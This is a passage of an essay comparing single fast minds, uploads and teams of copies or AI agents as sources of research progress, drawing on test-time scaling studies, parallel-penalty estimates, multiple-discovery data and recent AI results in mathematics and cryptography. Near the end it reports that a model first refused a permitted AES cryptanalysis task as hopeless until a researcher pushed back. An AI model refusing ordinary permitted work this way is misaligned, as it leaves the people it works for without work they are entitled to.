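Engineers on a team can share notes, whereas these models couldn't share any between their separate attempts. About two hundred people could each look up one point at the same time, then join their findings in pairs, then join the pairs, and have both 100-link paths in about seven rounds. The puzzle takes a long series of steps only for a solver who works alone. The experiment shows that voting is a poor substitute for a long line of thought, but real teams also combine their findings.

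Results on ordinary exam questions conflict. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) tested five open models on two years of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each model had three, six or nine rounds of up to 4,096 tokens, and either built on its earlier rounds or started afresh each time. Building on earlier rounds gave better results in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B, which solved 23 of 30 AIME problems by continuing and 9 by voting among fresh starts. The 4,096-token limit probably explains much of this, because it is short for a hard competition problem and only the continuing model could carry on where it had stopped. *L1* (2025), which used models trained to keep their reasoning to a set length, also found that longer reasoning almost always beat voting at the same token budget.

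Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, let each attempt run to its natural end and got the opposite result. Separate attempts did better than the same number of successive ones in both mathematics and programming. Voting among the successive answers didn't close the gap. Length didn't seem to be the cause, since putting up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code before a question made no real difference to accuracy.

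The main cause seemed to be that a model stops looking for new answers when it can see its earlier ones. Gu and colleagues call this "laziness". In one chain, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh answer to a problem whose solution is 735, then went through nearly the same steps and gave 147 again. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program at its fifth, seventh and eighth tries, though it had learned each time that the program failed a test.

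The successive attempts also used fewer tokens, so the comparison didn't hold computation equal. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) matched the number of tokens, and separate attempts were still much more likely to include a correct answer than up to 40 rounds of self-revision.

People, like these models, get stuck on their first idea, so a fast upload might spend its extra years on variations of one design. But a person can put a problem aside for a month and come back with a different view of it, which these models can't do. The comparison is a reason to expect some loss from working alone, but it doesn't show how large the loss would be.

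Longer thinking also stops helping at some point. *ParaThinker* (2025) reports that a small model gained nothing from extending a single chain of reasoning beyond about 32,000 tokens, which takes about eleven minutes to write at 50 tokens a second. The model kept improving when it ran several chains in parallel. In *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), a model given 16,000 tokens was about 22% more accurate when it split them among separate chains than when the experimenters kept telling it to wait and think more.

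Too much thinking can even lead to wrong answers on easy questions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to count a few fruits, such as an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant statements about probability to the question. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85–90% of the time when told to reason at length. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. The R1 figures are weaker evidence, because a model may write more when it is already confused. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy.

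In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) made AI agents keep working on tasks that take many actions until they had used up a set budget. Accuracy usually rose at first, then levelled off or fell. Separate runs at the same task often included a correct answer, but the agents couldn't reliably tell which one it was.

The most careful comparison of token use is in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested five cheap models on 350 tasks with up to four times the token allowance of a single attempt, and counted the tokens from every call, including those in which a model reviewed its own work. When the models wrote two programs and kept the one that passed more of the published examples, they gained 31 correct answers and lost none. Reviewing their own progress helped much less.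 On 160 office-style tasks in simulated apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 without these reviews and 55 when it reviewed its progress every two steps.

Making more attempts also has limits. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), a model that only makes fresh attempts often needs exponentially more computing for each further problem once it has solved the easy ones. To keep improving, it has to put more work into each answer.

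Yang and colleagues also compared the cheap models with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, answering once. This comparison is closer to Hutter's distinction, though we can't tell from a fourfold allowance what a hundredfold one would do. In programming, Flash had little room to improve because it solved 99 of 100 problems at the first attempt. In mathematics, the best use of the extra allowance raised its score from 46 to 52 out of 60, and Opus scored 57. On the app tasks, the best use raised Flash's score from 78 to 82 out of 160, while Opus completed 148.

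## What running many copies adds

Once an upload runs as fast as its chips allow, its owner needs more chips to get more thinking done, and the obvious use for them is to run a copy. The copy needs as much hardware as the original, so it is no cheaper to run, but nobody has to recruit or train it.

### What a copy has that a new hire lacks

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) compares copying a mind with raising a child, which in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. A person then needs several more years of education for skilled work, while a copy can start as soon as hardware is available. But a detailed upload might cost $8,000 an hour to run, and at that rate copying would mainly save time, because the money spent raising a child would buy only about 30 hours of thought.

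Running several copies could save a lot of training time. At five times human speed, one upload needed more than three years to learn the four specialties it lacked for the motor. Four copies could learn one each and finish in under ten months. No copy would have to remember all five subjects, and the firm could then make more copies of whichever specialist it was short of.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects employers to want trainees who vary a lot and workers who vary very little, which makes sense if they plan to copy only the best trainee. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies of one person by different methods, an experiment no human school can run because no two of its pupils start out the same. The employer would test all the copies and use the best performer as the template for the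 next round.

An owner could also duplicate a whole team, which Hanson expects to be the usual practice. Ten engineers who have worked together for a decade know who checks whose calculations and whose estimates are too optimistic. A rival firm can hire ten equally good engineers, but they won't know each other's habits as well. With uploads, the firm could run a second copy of the team to try the motor design that the first had rejected.

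"The Duplicator", an essay in Holden Karnofsky's *The Most Important Century* series on Cold Takes, describes what copies of people whose time is scarce could do. Copies of Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could work at every level of the company and make the decisions he would. Copies of the biologist Jennifer Doudna could follow up the ideas she has no time for, and others could train in physics or computer science and work with her. In an engineering firm, the equivalent might be the one person who understands why the bearings keep failing, and whose help colleagues are waiting for.

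The owner can also choose which moment to copy from. Shulman suggests saving an upload's state regularly, finding the point at which it worked best, and starting a copy from that point for each short task. The owner deletes the copy when the task is done. Every task would then go to a rested, alert engineer, without altering the brain to remove its need for sleep. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on tasks under an hour. Hanson calls such short-lived copies "spurs" and estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three.

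Deleting a copy erases whatever it learned. This hardly matters if its job was to check a stress calculation, but it matters a great deal in design work, where engineers need to remember what failed. The scheme also needs an engineer who doesn't mind being deleted at the end of the workday as long as other copies carry on. Shulman calls a group of copies with that attitude a superorganism, and thinks some people already hold views that would allow it. In a survey of philosophers that he cites, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

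### The parallel penalty

A hundred copies rarely do a hundred times the work of one. A common way to write the loss is

output = speed × N<sup>k</sup>

where N is the number of copies and one copy at human speed produces one unit. The exponent k is the parallel penalty. At k = 1 nothing is lost, and at k = 0 extra copies add nothing at all.

At k = 0.5, N<sup>k</sup> is the square root of N. A hundred copies at human speed then produce 10 units, ten copies at ten times human speed produce about 32, and one mind at a hundred times human speed produces 100, although each arrangement does a hundred hours of thinking per hour of outside time.

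| k | 100 copies at human speed | 10 copies at 10 times speed | Engineers needed to match one mind at 100 times speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 | 25 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 32 | 10,000 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 40 | 2,200 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 63 | 320 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Development of the invented aircraft motor followed this rule with k = 0.5, so one engineer alone would need about 1,900 years. A hundred copies at human speed would need 190 years, and ten copies at ten times human speed would need 60. A single mind at a hundred times human speed would need about 20 years, the same as the firm of 10,000.

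A detailed upload on ordinary chips could not run anywhere near a hundred times human speed. At five times human speed and k = 0.5, one upload matches 25 engineers. At $200 an hour each, the engineers would cost about $5,000 an hour, while renting the upload's chips would cost $40,000, or 8 times as much. Counting only hours of thought, the upload was 40 times as expensive. Doubling its speed again would double its output, but adding a second copy would raise output by only 41%. An owner should therefore increase speed as far as possible before adding copies.

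The penalty does not stop growth if the number of copies keeps growing. At k = 0.5, a population of copies that doubles every year raises research output by 41% a year. Karnofsky argues that a similar loop drove economic growth for most of history, with more people producing more ideas, the ideas raising output, and the output feeding more people. The loop ended when richer families began to have fewer children. Cheap copying would restore it, and Karnofsky thinks the world economy could then double every year or even every month. This would require the number of copies to grow faster than new ideas get harder to find, and each copy to earn more than it costs. An upload that costs $8,000 per hour of thought would not earn that much.

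### Published values of k

The best-known recent figure for the penalty on adding researchers in parallel is an exponent of 0.6, from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. The paper models an AI company with 30 copies of each of its researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. With the penalty, 30 times as many researchers produce 30^0.6, or about 7.7, times the research effort, while 30 times the speed produces the full 30. The model also attributes half of progress to computing power for experiments, which reduces the two gains to 2.8 and 5.5. Forethought says in a footnote that it knows of no good evidence about the exponent's value.

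Other forecasters of AI progress have used values of k as low as 0.4, a figure that seems to come from studies of software teams. Hanson has argued that, where people have measured it, research progress grows more like the square root of the number of researchers, which would make k about 0.5.

Growth economists call the same loss the "stepping on toes" effect. They estimate it from data on how much research countries or industries do and how fast they add to knowledge. The estimates tend to be higher when economists measure research by the number of people doing it, and lower when the data cover only rich countries. It is also hard to separate crowding in these data from another cause of falling returns, that each new idea is harder to find than the last.

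A single exponent probably can't describe teams of every size. At k = 0.4, a thousand researchers match a hundred who think 2.5 times as fast, which is believable. But they also match one researcher who thinks 16 times as fast, which is hard to believe. The penalty is probably milder in small teams. If k is nearer 0.8 there, a mind at five times human speed is worth 7 or 8 engineers instead of 25.

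For very large teams, the formula fails in the other direction. At k = 0.5, it implies that 480 billion engineers could deliver the aircraft motor in a day, which is absurd because somebody has to build and test a prototype before anyone can improve it. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) makes the same criticism of the standard growth models, arguing that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Trammell proposes that the available tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. If so, extra copies beyond that limit would add nothing until somebody invented better tools, such as a simulator good enough to test many changes at once.

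### Which causes copies would escape

Whether copies would lose efficiency in large groups, like human teams, depends on what causes the loss. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a rule now known as Brooks's law. Newcomers have to learn the project, and teaching them takes time from the people already working on it. The number of pairs who may need to talk also grows much faster than the team, from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred. And some jobs, such as pregnancy in Brooks's example, can't be divided among more people.

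Copying people already on the project avoids most of the teaching that new engineers need, which largely removes the main reason behind Brooks's law. Suppose the motor is six months late. Five new engineers might need three months to learn why the team chose its magnets and gave up on its first cooling system, while five copies of the lead engineer would already know.

Copies would still have to do much of the communicating that a human team does. Sotala suggests that they would misunderstand each other less than people do, because some human misunderstandings come from attaching different ideas to the same words. But copies start to differ as soon as they start work. After a month, each of a hundred copies would have a month of experience that the others lack. Merging their memories would require understanding the brain better than is needed to make an upload. Without that understanding,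 the copies would have to share what they learned through reports and meetings, as people do.

Yudkowsky points out that in the 1999 chess game between Kasparov and the World, the World's voters had thousands of times as many synapses as Kasparov and still lost. Most of them played too weakly to help. If they had been AIs, he argues, they could have copied the best player's skill to everyone. One player could also have studied a position closely and passed that state of mind to a hundred others, who would each have explored a variation and then pooled what they found. An upload that had just understood the position could likewise be copied a hundred times, but the copies could pool their findings only by talking. The game is weak evidence in any case, because Kasparov was reading the World's forum.

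Yudkowsky also has the broader impression that science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. He sees no more change between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. He considers several possible explanations, including that problems get harder about as fast as fields add people, or that discoveries have to wait for other discoveries. He concedes that if either fully explains the pattern, AIs spreading onto more hardware would do little better than human scientists.

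His other explanations concern human behaviour. Old scientists may have to retire before new ideas can win acceptance, as the physicist Max Planck remarked. Funding bodies may send good researchers to unimportant problems. Or an organisation may have room for only one to five "heroes", and other talented people stop trying when they sense that the important positions are taken. Yudkowsky admits that the last explanation isn't very plausible, but he thinks the causes lie mostly in human institutions and would not apply to a single AI spread over more hardware.

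An upload is a worse case than that AI because it has a human's instincts about status. If an ambitious engineer is copied a hundred times, every copy will have expected to lead the project. Sotala warns that uploads might cooperate no better than people do now, in which case their numbers would drive down their own wages without giving them any joint power. Hanson is more hopeful, expecting copies of one person to trust each other more than family members do and to avoid jobs that would set them against each other. But he also expects favouritism among copies to be a worse problem than favouritism in families, which could bias design reviews. Shulman proposes deleting copies before their loyalties diverge.

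Hanson doubts that better cooperation would transform an economy. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, he notes that people already have good ways to cooperate, including talk, reputation and family ties, and that they regularly give up some cooperation for flexibility and specialisation. A firm could hire only from one family today, but few large firms do.

Two causes of the penalty remain even for copies that need no teaching and never quarrel. Some steps have to wait for others, as with the windings and the cooling, and researchers duplicate each other's ideas. Trammell explains that duplication hurts research more than ordinary production because a second factory doubles the supply of motors, while a second team that arrives at the same blueprint adds almost nothing. Copies are especially likely to duplicate ideas because they have the same training and hunches.

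### Shared blind spots

Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. If the uploaded engineer always underestimated vibration, every copy will too, including the copies who check the design.

Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem in surveys. If N people give answers whose correlation with each other is ρ, they provide only as much information as

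N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred copies count as about nine independent advisers, and no number of copies can count as more than ten. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is two.

In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave exam questions to teams of 1 to 30 copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each copy answered alone, then saw the others' answers and revised its own twice. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty copies produced no more variety of answers than one. On math problems with open answers, thirty copies that saw each other's answers produced as much variety as about 1.8 independent copies, while thirty that revised without seeing each other's work produced as much as about 6.

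Low variety does harm when copies share mistakes. These copies were right and wrong on the same questions, so adding more of them soon stopped adding independent evidence. The debate itself contributed little, since copies that saw only their own earlier answers, or unrelated text, improved about as much as copies that saw one another's answers. The only change Bertalanič and Fortuna found that raised the limit on independent evidence was mixing models from different developers.

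This limit applies when the copies all answer the same question, but engineers on a team mostly do different jobs. A hundred copies who each design a different part don't need to disagree. Their shared blind spots are a problem when they choose which design to pursue and when they check it.

An owner could reduce the problem by uploading several people. Hanson expects teams of uploads to be alike in traits such as age but to differ in their sources of information and styles of thinking. Trammell thinks AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones, because developers can retrain a neural network far more freely than anyone can retrain a brain. Uploads are harder to vary this way. Their owner can give copies different careers, but twenty years in another specialty may not change how someone reacts to a warning that a design won't work.

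### Whether copying stars multiplies their results

Some enthusiasts picture a million copies of a top researcher, each a hundred times as productive as the average researcher and running a million times as fast as a human. Multiplying these figures, they conclude that three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second. Hanson objects first that a million such minds would cost at least as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them.

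His other objections apply to smaller numbers too. A researcher's record reflects talent, luck, and whether the problem was ready to be solved. The gap between researchers' publication counts is therefore much wider than anyone could have predicted when they started. If a firm copies the engineer with the most patents and assigns the copies to other problems, it should expect them to do good work but not to repeat the record. Uploading does let the firm choose someone with a long record, though, which makes luck easier to separate from skill.

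Hanson also argues that most innovation happens outside formal research, as people make and use things, and that advances in one field rely on advances in others. If useful innovation rose in proportion to the number of researchers, countries that spend more on research should grow much faster than others, and he sees little sign that they do. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a country that spends little on research can still grow by using other countries' discoveries.

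People usually reply that talent matters more as the work gets harder. Two mediocre engineers can do twice as many routine calculations as one, but perhaps no number of them would find the design that a brilliant engineer finds. If so, copying the brilliant engineer would be worth far more than average pay or publication counts suggest. But the second copy adds less than the first, since the first may already have found the design.

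### Teams of AI agents

AI agents, language models that take actions with software tools, already avoid several of the problems that hold back human teams. Instances of one model start with the same training and can share files immediately. They are the best available test of whether the penalty disappears without those problems.

So far, adding more agents has not reliably improved results. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six kinds of team on ten tests of reasoning, programming and tool use. One kind of team did better than the single agent, with an average accuracy of 79.70% against 76.65%. The other five did worse, by between 1.71 and 8.76 percentage points. A team whose members debated gained 9.67 points on one programming test, but its average accuracy across all ten tests was nearly 2 points lower than the single agent's, and it used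 1.39 times as many tokens.

The type of task seems to matter more than whether a team does it. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, with the same tools, instructions and computing for teams and single agents. Teams did up to 80.8% better than single agents on financial questions that divide into separate parts, but up to 70.0% worse on planning tasks in which each step depends on the last. The agents in these teams don't have to learn a new colleague's habits, so personalities are unlikely to explain the loss on planning. The result fits the view that dependent steps limit any team, including a team of copies.

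Because total computing was held equal, that result shows the effect of dividing a fixed amount of computing among agents. An owner who adds a tenth upload also adds a tenth set of chips, so the total grows. Splitting one agent's budget among several can make a task go worse even where extra agents with their own budgets would have helped a little. The 70% loss is therefore a reason not to divide sequential work, but it does not give a value for k.

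Better-organised teams can make modest gains. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports 57% accuracy for a team that adapts to its work, against 51.9% for a single agent using the same model. The researchers plan to compare three uses of the same computing budget: training a stronger model, giving one model longer to think, and dividing the work among many agents. For agents that deal with customers, *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that the burden of proof lies with whoever proposes a team.

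Researchers have studied very large teams much less. Bertalanič and Fortuna cite 2025 work by Qian and colleagues, which tested teams of more than a thousand agents and found that the gains levelled off along an S-shaped curve. A ceiling like Trammell's would produce that shape, but so can a test with a maximum score once the team has solved most of it.

Measuring k directly would require a problem with room for improvement and a fixed deadline. Trammell proposes having increasingly large groups of agents try to make a small language model train faster, and recording how far each group gets in the same time. Because every group would start from the same point, the experiment could separate the effect of crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem. Repeating it with better tools for dividing the work would show how far the ceiling can move. He says researchers have barely studied the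 question.

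## Whether human-level insight can find what teams miss

A hundred copies of one engineer share that engineer's hunches. If the original would never have thought of the right design, the copies probably won't either, and the firm needs a different person rather than more hours of work from the same one.

Some advances seem to have depended on a single idea. SIKE was a scheme for exchanging secret keys that NIST, the US standards agency, was considering as protection against quantum computers. Specialists had been studying the mathematics behind it since 2011 without noticing that a theorem about curves, published by Ernst Kani in 1997, applied to it. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used the theorem to break SIKE, and their program recovered a key in about an hour on one processor core.

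If an idea is merely rare, though, a large team is more likely to find it. Suppose the aircraft motor needs an idea that each engineer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding in a given year. Ten engineers would take a thousand years on average to find it. An upload running at five times human speed would take two thousand, because it has only as many chances as five engineers. The firm of 10,000 would take one year.

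An upload does better if the idea could only occur to an unusual person. Say one engineer in a thousand has a one in ten chance of having it each year and the rest have none. An upload of such a person, running at five times human speed, would take two years on average. About 99% of ten-person teams include no one like that and would never have the idea. But the firm of 10,000 employs about ten such people and would still need only a year on average. The upload's owner would also have had to choose the right person to upload before anyone knew what the idea was.

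The case that human-level insight can find what teams miss depends on how often only one person is likely to discover an idea, and on how often organisations fail to use good ideas from their own employees.

### Whether somebody else would have found it

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published 148 examples of discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. According to *The physicists’ philosophy of physics* (2024), Ogburn and Thomas took their examples from histories of astronomy, mathematics, chemistry, psychology, "practical mechanical invention" and several other fields. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes his hypothesis that single discoveries,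 not multiple ones, are the exception that needs explaining. A discovery may be credited to only one person because others working on the same problem stopped when they heard it had been solved.

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's collection of 264 multiple discoveries with what chance would produce. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples at random.

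| Number of people who reach for the same apple | Apples, out of 1,000 | Merton's multiple discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | – |
| One | 368 | – |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The match is close for twos, threes and fours. If discovery works like this, multiples are common, but more than a third of the available discoveries still go unmade in any one period. An extra person of ordinary ability would have a 37% chance of reaching for an apple that nobody else touches. That chance falls to 5% in a crowded field with three people for every apple, and rises to about 90% in a neglected field with ten apples for every person. A new mind therefore doesn't have to be brilliant to find something others miss, and it adds most where few people are looking.

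Newer data suggest why the last row fits badly. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) searched citation records for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work, and used a language model to identify 624 breakthroughs from 1900 to 2020 that were made more than once. The number of people who made each breakthrough followed a power law, so a few attracted far more people than they would have if researchers had picked problems independently. If researchers crowd around the same problems, they leave more of the others alone than Price's pickers would.

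All these counts depend on what one accepts as the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn studied the dozen or so people credited with discovering the conservation of energy, and thought they had found different pieces of what later became one theory. Nobody can count the ideas in the first row of the table, because nobody can list ideas that no one has had. But the lists do show that many famous ideas could have come from more than one person at the time. An upload would only have produced those ideas sooner.

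Economists have tested the importance of individuals more directly, by studying what happens when a leading scientist dies young. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) followed the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The loss was largest among co-authors who had worked on similar ideas, so the dead scientists had probably supplied ideas as well as money and contacts.

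*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined whole fields after the deaths of 452 star scientists. The stars' collaborators published much less in those fields, while people who had never worked with the stars published about 8% more. These outsiders' new papers drew on different literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The outsiders seem to have held back while the star was alive.

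So the stars were hard for the people around them to replace, but their fields did well without them. Neither study shows whether anyone else would have had the idea that made each star famous, because most had already published it. The second study does suggest a danger in uploading a great engineer, because the upload, unlike a human authority who eventually retires, could dominate its field for as long as someone pays to run it.

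### Why research moved into teams

People who work alone once produced a large share of the best work, but they no longer do, which suggests that lone insight may not be the main source of progress. *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi, 2007) measured team size across 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. By 2000, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Expensive equipment can't be the whole reason for the shift, because the share of mathematics papers written by teams also rose, from 19% to 57%.

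One of the three, the economist Benjamin Jones, calls his explanation the burden of knowledge. Each generation has to learn more than the last before it reaches the frontier. People respond by studying for longer and specialising, so they need colleagues to cover what they haven't learned. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), Jones showed that inventors were getting their first patents later in life, moving between fields less and working in larger teams. Inventors also specialised and teamed up more in fields with more earlier work to master. In a related study, he found that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their main achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

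Larger teams cover more ground, but their work seems to be less disruptive. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) used later citations to score more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. A work counts as disruptive if later papers cite it without the sources it built on, since it has replaced them, and as developing those sources if later papers cite them together. As teams grew from one person to fifty, disruption rankings fell by about 70 percentiles for papers and 30 for patents. Most of the effect appeared within individual careers, with the same people doing more disruptive work in smaller teams.

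The measure has since drawn a lot of criticism. Reference lists have grown longer, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both a work and one of its sources, whatever the work contributed. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this and found that the relationship with team size was very small, and that it reversed for teams of eight or more. People also choose their teams. A researcher with a strange idea may work alone because nobody else wants to join, in which case the idea led to the small team, not the other way round. The disruption findings are far less well established than the growth of teams, and I would not put much weight on them as support for a lone upload.

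### A mind with centuries to study

Jones's explanation implies that a fast upload could have an advantage that doesn't depend on talent. Almost nobody can spend 45 years mastering three fields before starting work. An upload running at a hundred times human speed could master them in under six months, though at five times human speed it would need nine years, and all three fields would have advanced in that time.

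A mind expert in two fields would be worth more than the two specialists it replaces. A geometer and a cryptographer in neighbouring offices would have broken SIKE only if one had happened to mention the right theorem to the other. Someone who knew both subjects well could have made the connection alone. Ten fields form 45 pairs and thirty form 435, so the number of possible connections grows much faster than the amount of study.

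Nobody knows how many fields a human brain can hold. People forget what they don't use, and a mathematician who spends fifteen years on chemistry will come back rusty. An upload with an ordinary memory might forget its second subject while learning its tenth. It could leave notes for itself, but they wouldn't include connections it hadn't yet made.

Language models offer a partial test because their training is very broad. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs in a set of points can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the disproof used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. The burden of knowledge would lead us to expect such a connection from a very well-read mind. Human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, so specialists could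 build on the connection once the model had found it.

### What AI found in mathematics and cryptography

The biggest test came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems in mathematics. Of these results, 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model, which got results on about 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates that each result took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the cost per result, including failures, was between $1,100 and $11,000, which would pay for roughly 8 to 80 minutes of a detailed upload's thought.

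One of the papers proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that fixing one determines the other. Roughly, it states that no efficient method can tell puzzles in which nearly all constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can, unless many other hard problems are easy too. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, printed her first reactions. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", and she called the code "alien craziness". Specialists had not been using this code.

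The field seems to have missed this idea, but Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof based on a more natural code, so humans may not have needed the strange one. People were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone of their own in September, as rumours of an AI proof spread. Nobody can say how long the full proof would have taken them.

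Other results in the release vary in the same way. Aaronson writes that many of his colleagues had been closing in on one of the quantum computing problems that the model solved, which suggests that the model reached the answer sooner than they would have. The answer to another question, which he and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007, was the opposite of what most experts expected. Researchers who expect the wrong answer will put most of their effort into proving it, and adding more people with the same expectation won't help much. The first proof that a whole strip of the complex plane contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function runs to 199 pages, but Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

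Machines now seem to produce multiple discoveries too. On November 23, Anthropic released a proof that two classes of algebraic formulas, VP and VNP, are different, which had been an open question since the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The two proofs give different numerical bounds, as Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, so OpenAI did not simply repeat Anthropic's result. If the companies worked independently, this is another example of what Merton described. It also suggests that by November any sufficiently strong model could have found a proof, much as more than one Victorian naturalist could have discovered natural selection.

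The best-documented case is in cryptography. HAWK, a candidate for NIST's next digital signature standard, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found an attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Earlier researchers had shown that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would make an attack possible, but they had not established whether an attacker could find such a symmetry. The model found one, which reduced the expected work of recovering a key for the smallest version of HAWK from 2<sup>64</sup> steps to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of 67 million.

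The researcher who ran the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice about project management. Several instances of the model worked together, and one dismissed the crucial idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it. A human team can lose a good idea if someone senior enough dismisses it in the same way.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack on HAWK uses no fundamentally new mathematics but combines well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. He adds that so few people have worked on the hard problems behind this kind of cryptography that no one can be certain better attacks don't exist. In Price's terms, HAWK was an apple in a part of the orchard with few pickers. The reviewers probably lacked time and attention rather than genius, and an upload of a competent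 specialist could supply those, as could a newly hired specialist.

Anthropic's second attack, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, shows how low expectations can hinder research. At first the model refused to try, on the grounds that nobody could improve on existing attacks against such a well-studied cipher. It made progress only after a researcher told it that models tend to assume the problem is impossible and don't try. The resulting attack was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, though still far from practical.

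### The cost of checking an answer

The HAWK attack was much easier to check than the AES attack. It runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can see whether it recovers the key. The AES attack needs far too many steps for anyone to run. The model found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

Mathematicians can reduce the work of checking a proof by translating it into a language such as Lean, in which a computer verifies every step. About 42% of the 372 results in October came with a complete Lean certificate, and so did the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic's models in November. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that this proof is 17.4 million lines long. The Unique Games proof had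 a certificate before any human had understood it.

Translating a proof into formal language used to be slow enough to cancel much of the benefit. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the example of Harald Helfgott, who announced in 2013 that he had proved that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages and was formally verified only in November 2026. That September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November the company could do it in 30 hours. People still have to check that the formal statement means what it should, but that takes much less work than reading the proof.

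A solver needs less insight when answers are easy to check. If a computer can reject wrong answers almost instantly, a model can try thousands of unlikely ideas and keep the one that works, whereas a person who needs a month to test each guess has to guess well.

The rank record for elliptic curves is an extreme example. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, and its rank is the number of independent starting points needed to build all the solutions that are fractions, apart from a finite set. A curve of rank 28 held the record from 2006 until Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found one of rank 29 in 2024. Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains that both came from the same family of curves. Every curve in the family has at least 17 independent points, and the researchers searched for curves with more, such as the 2024 curve, which has 12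 extra.

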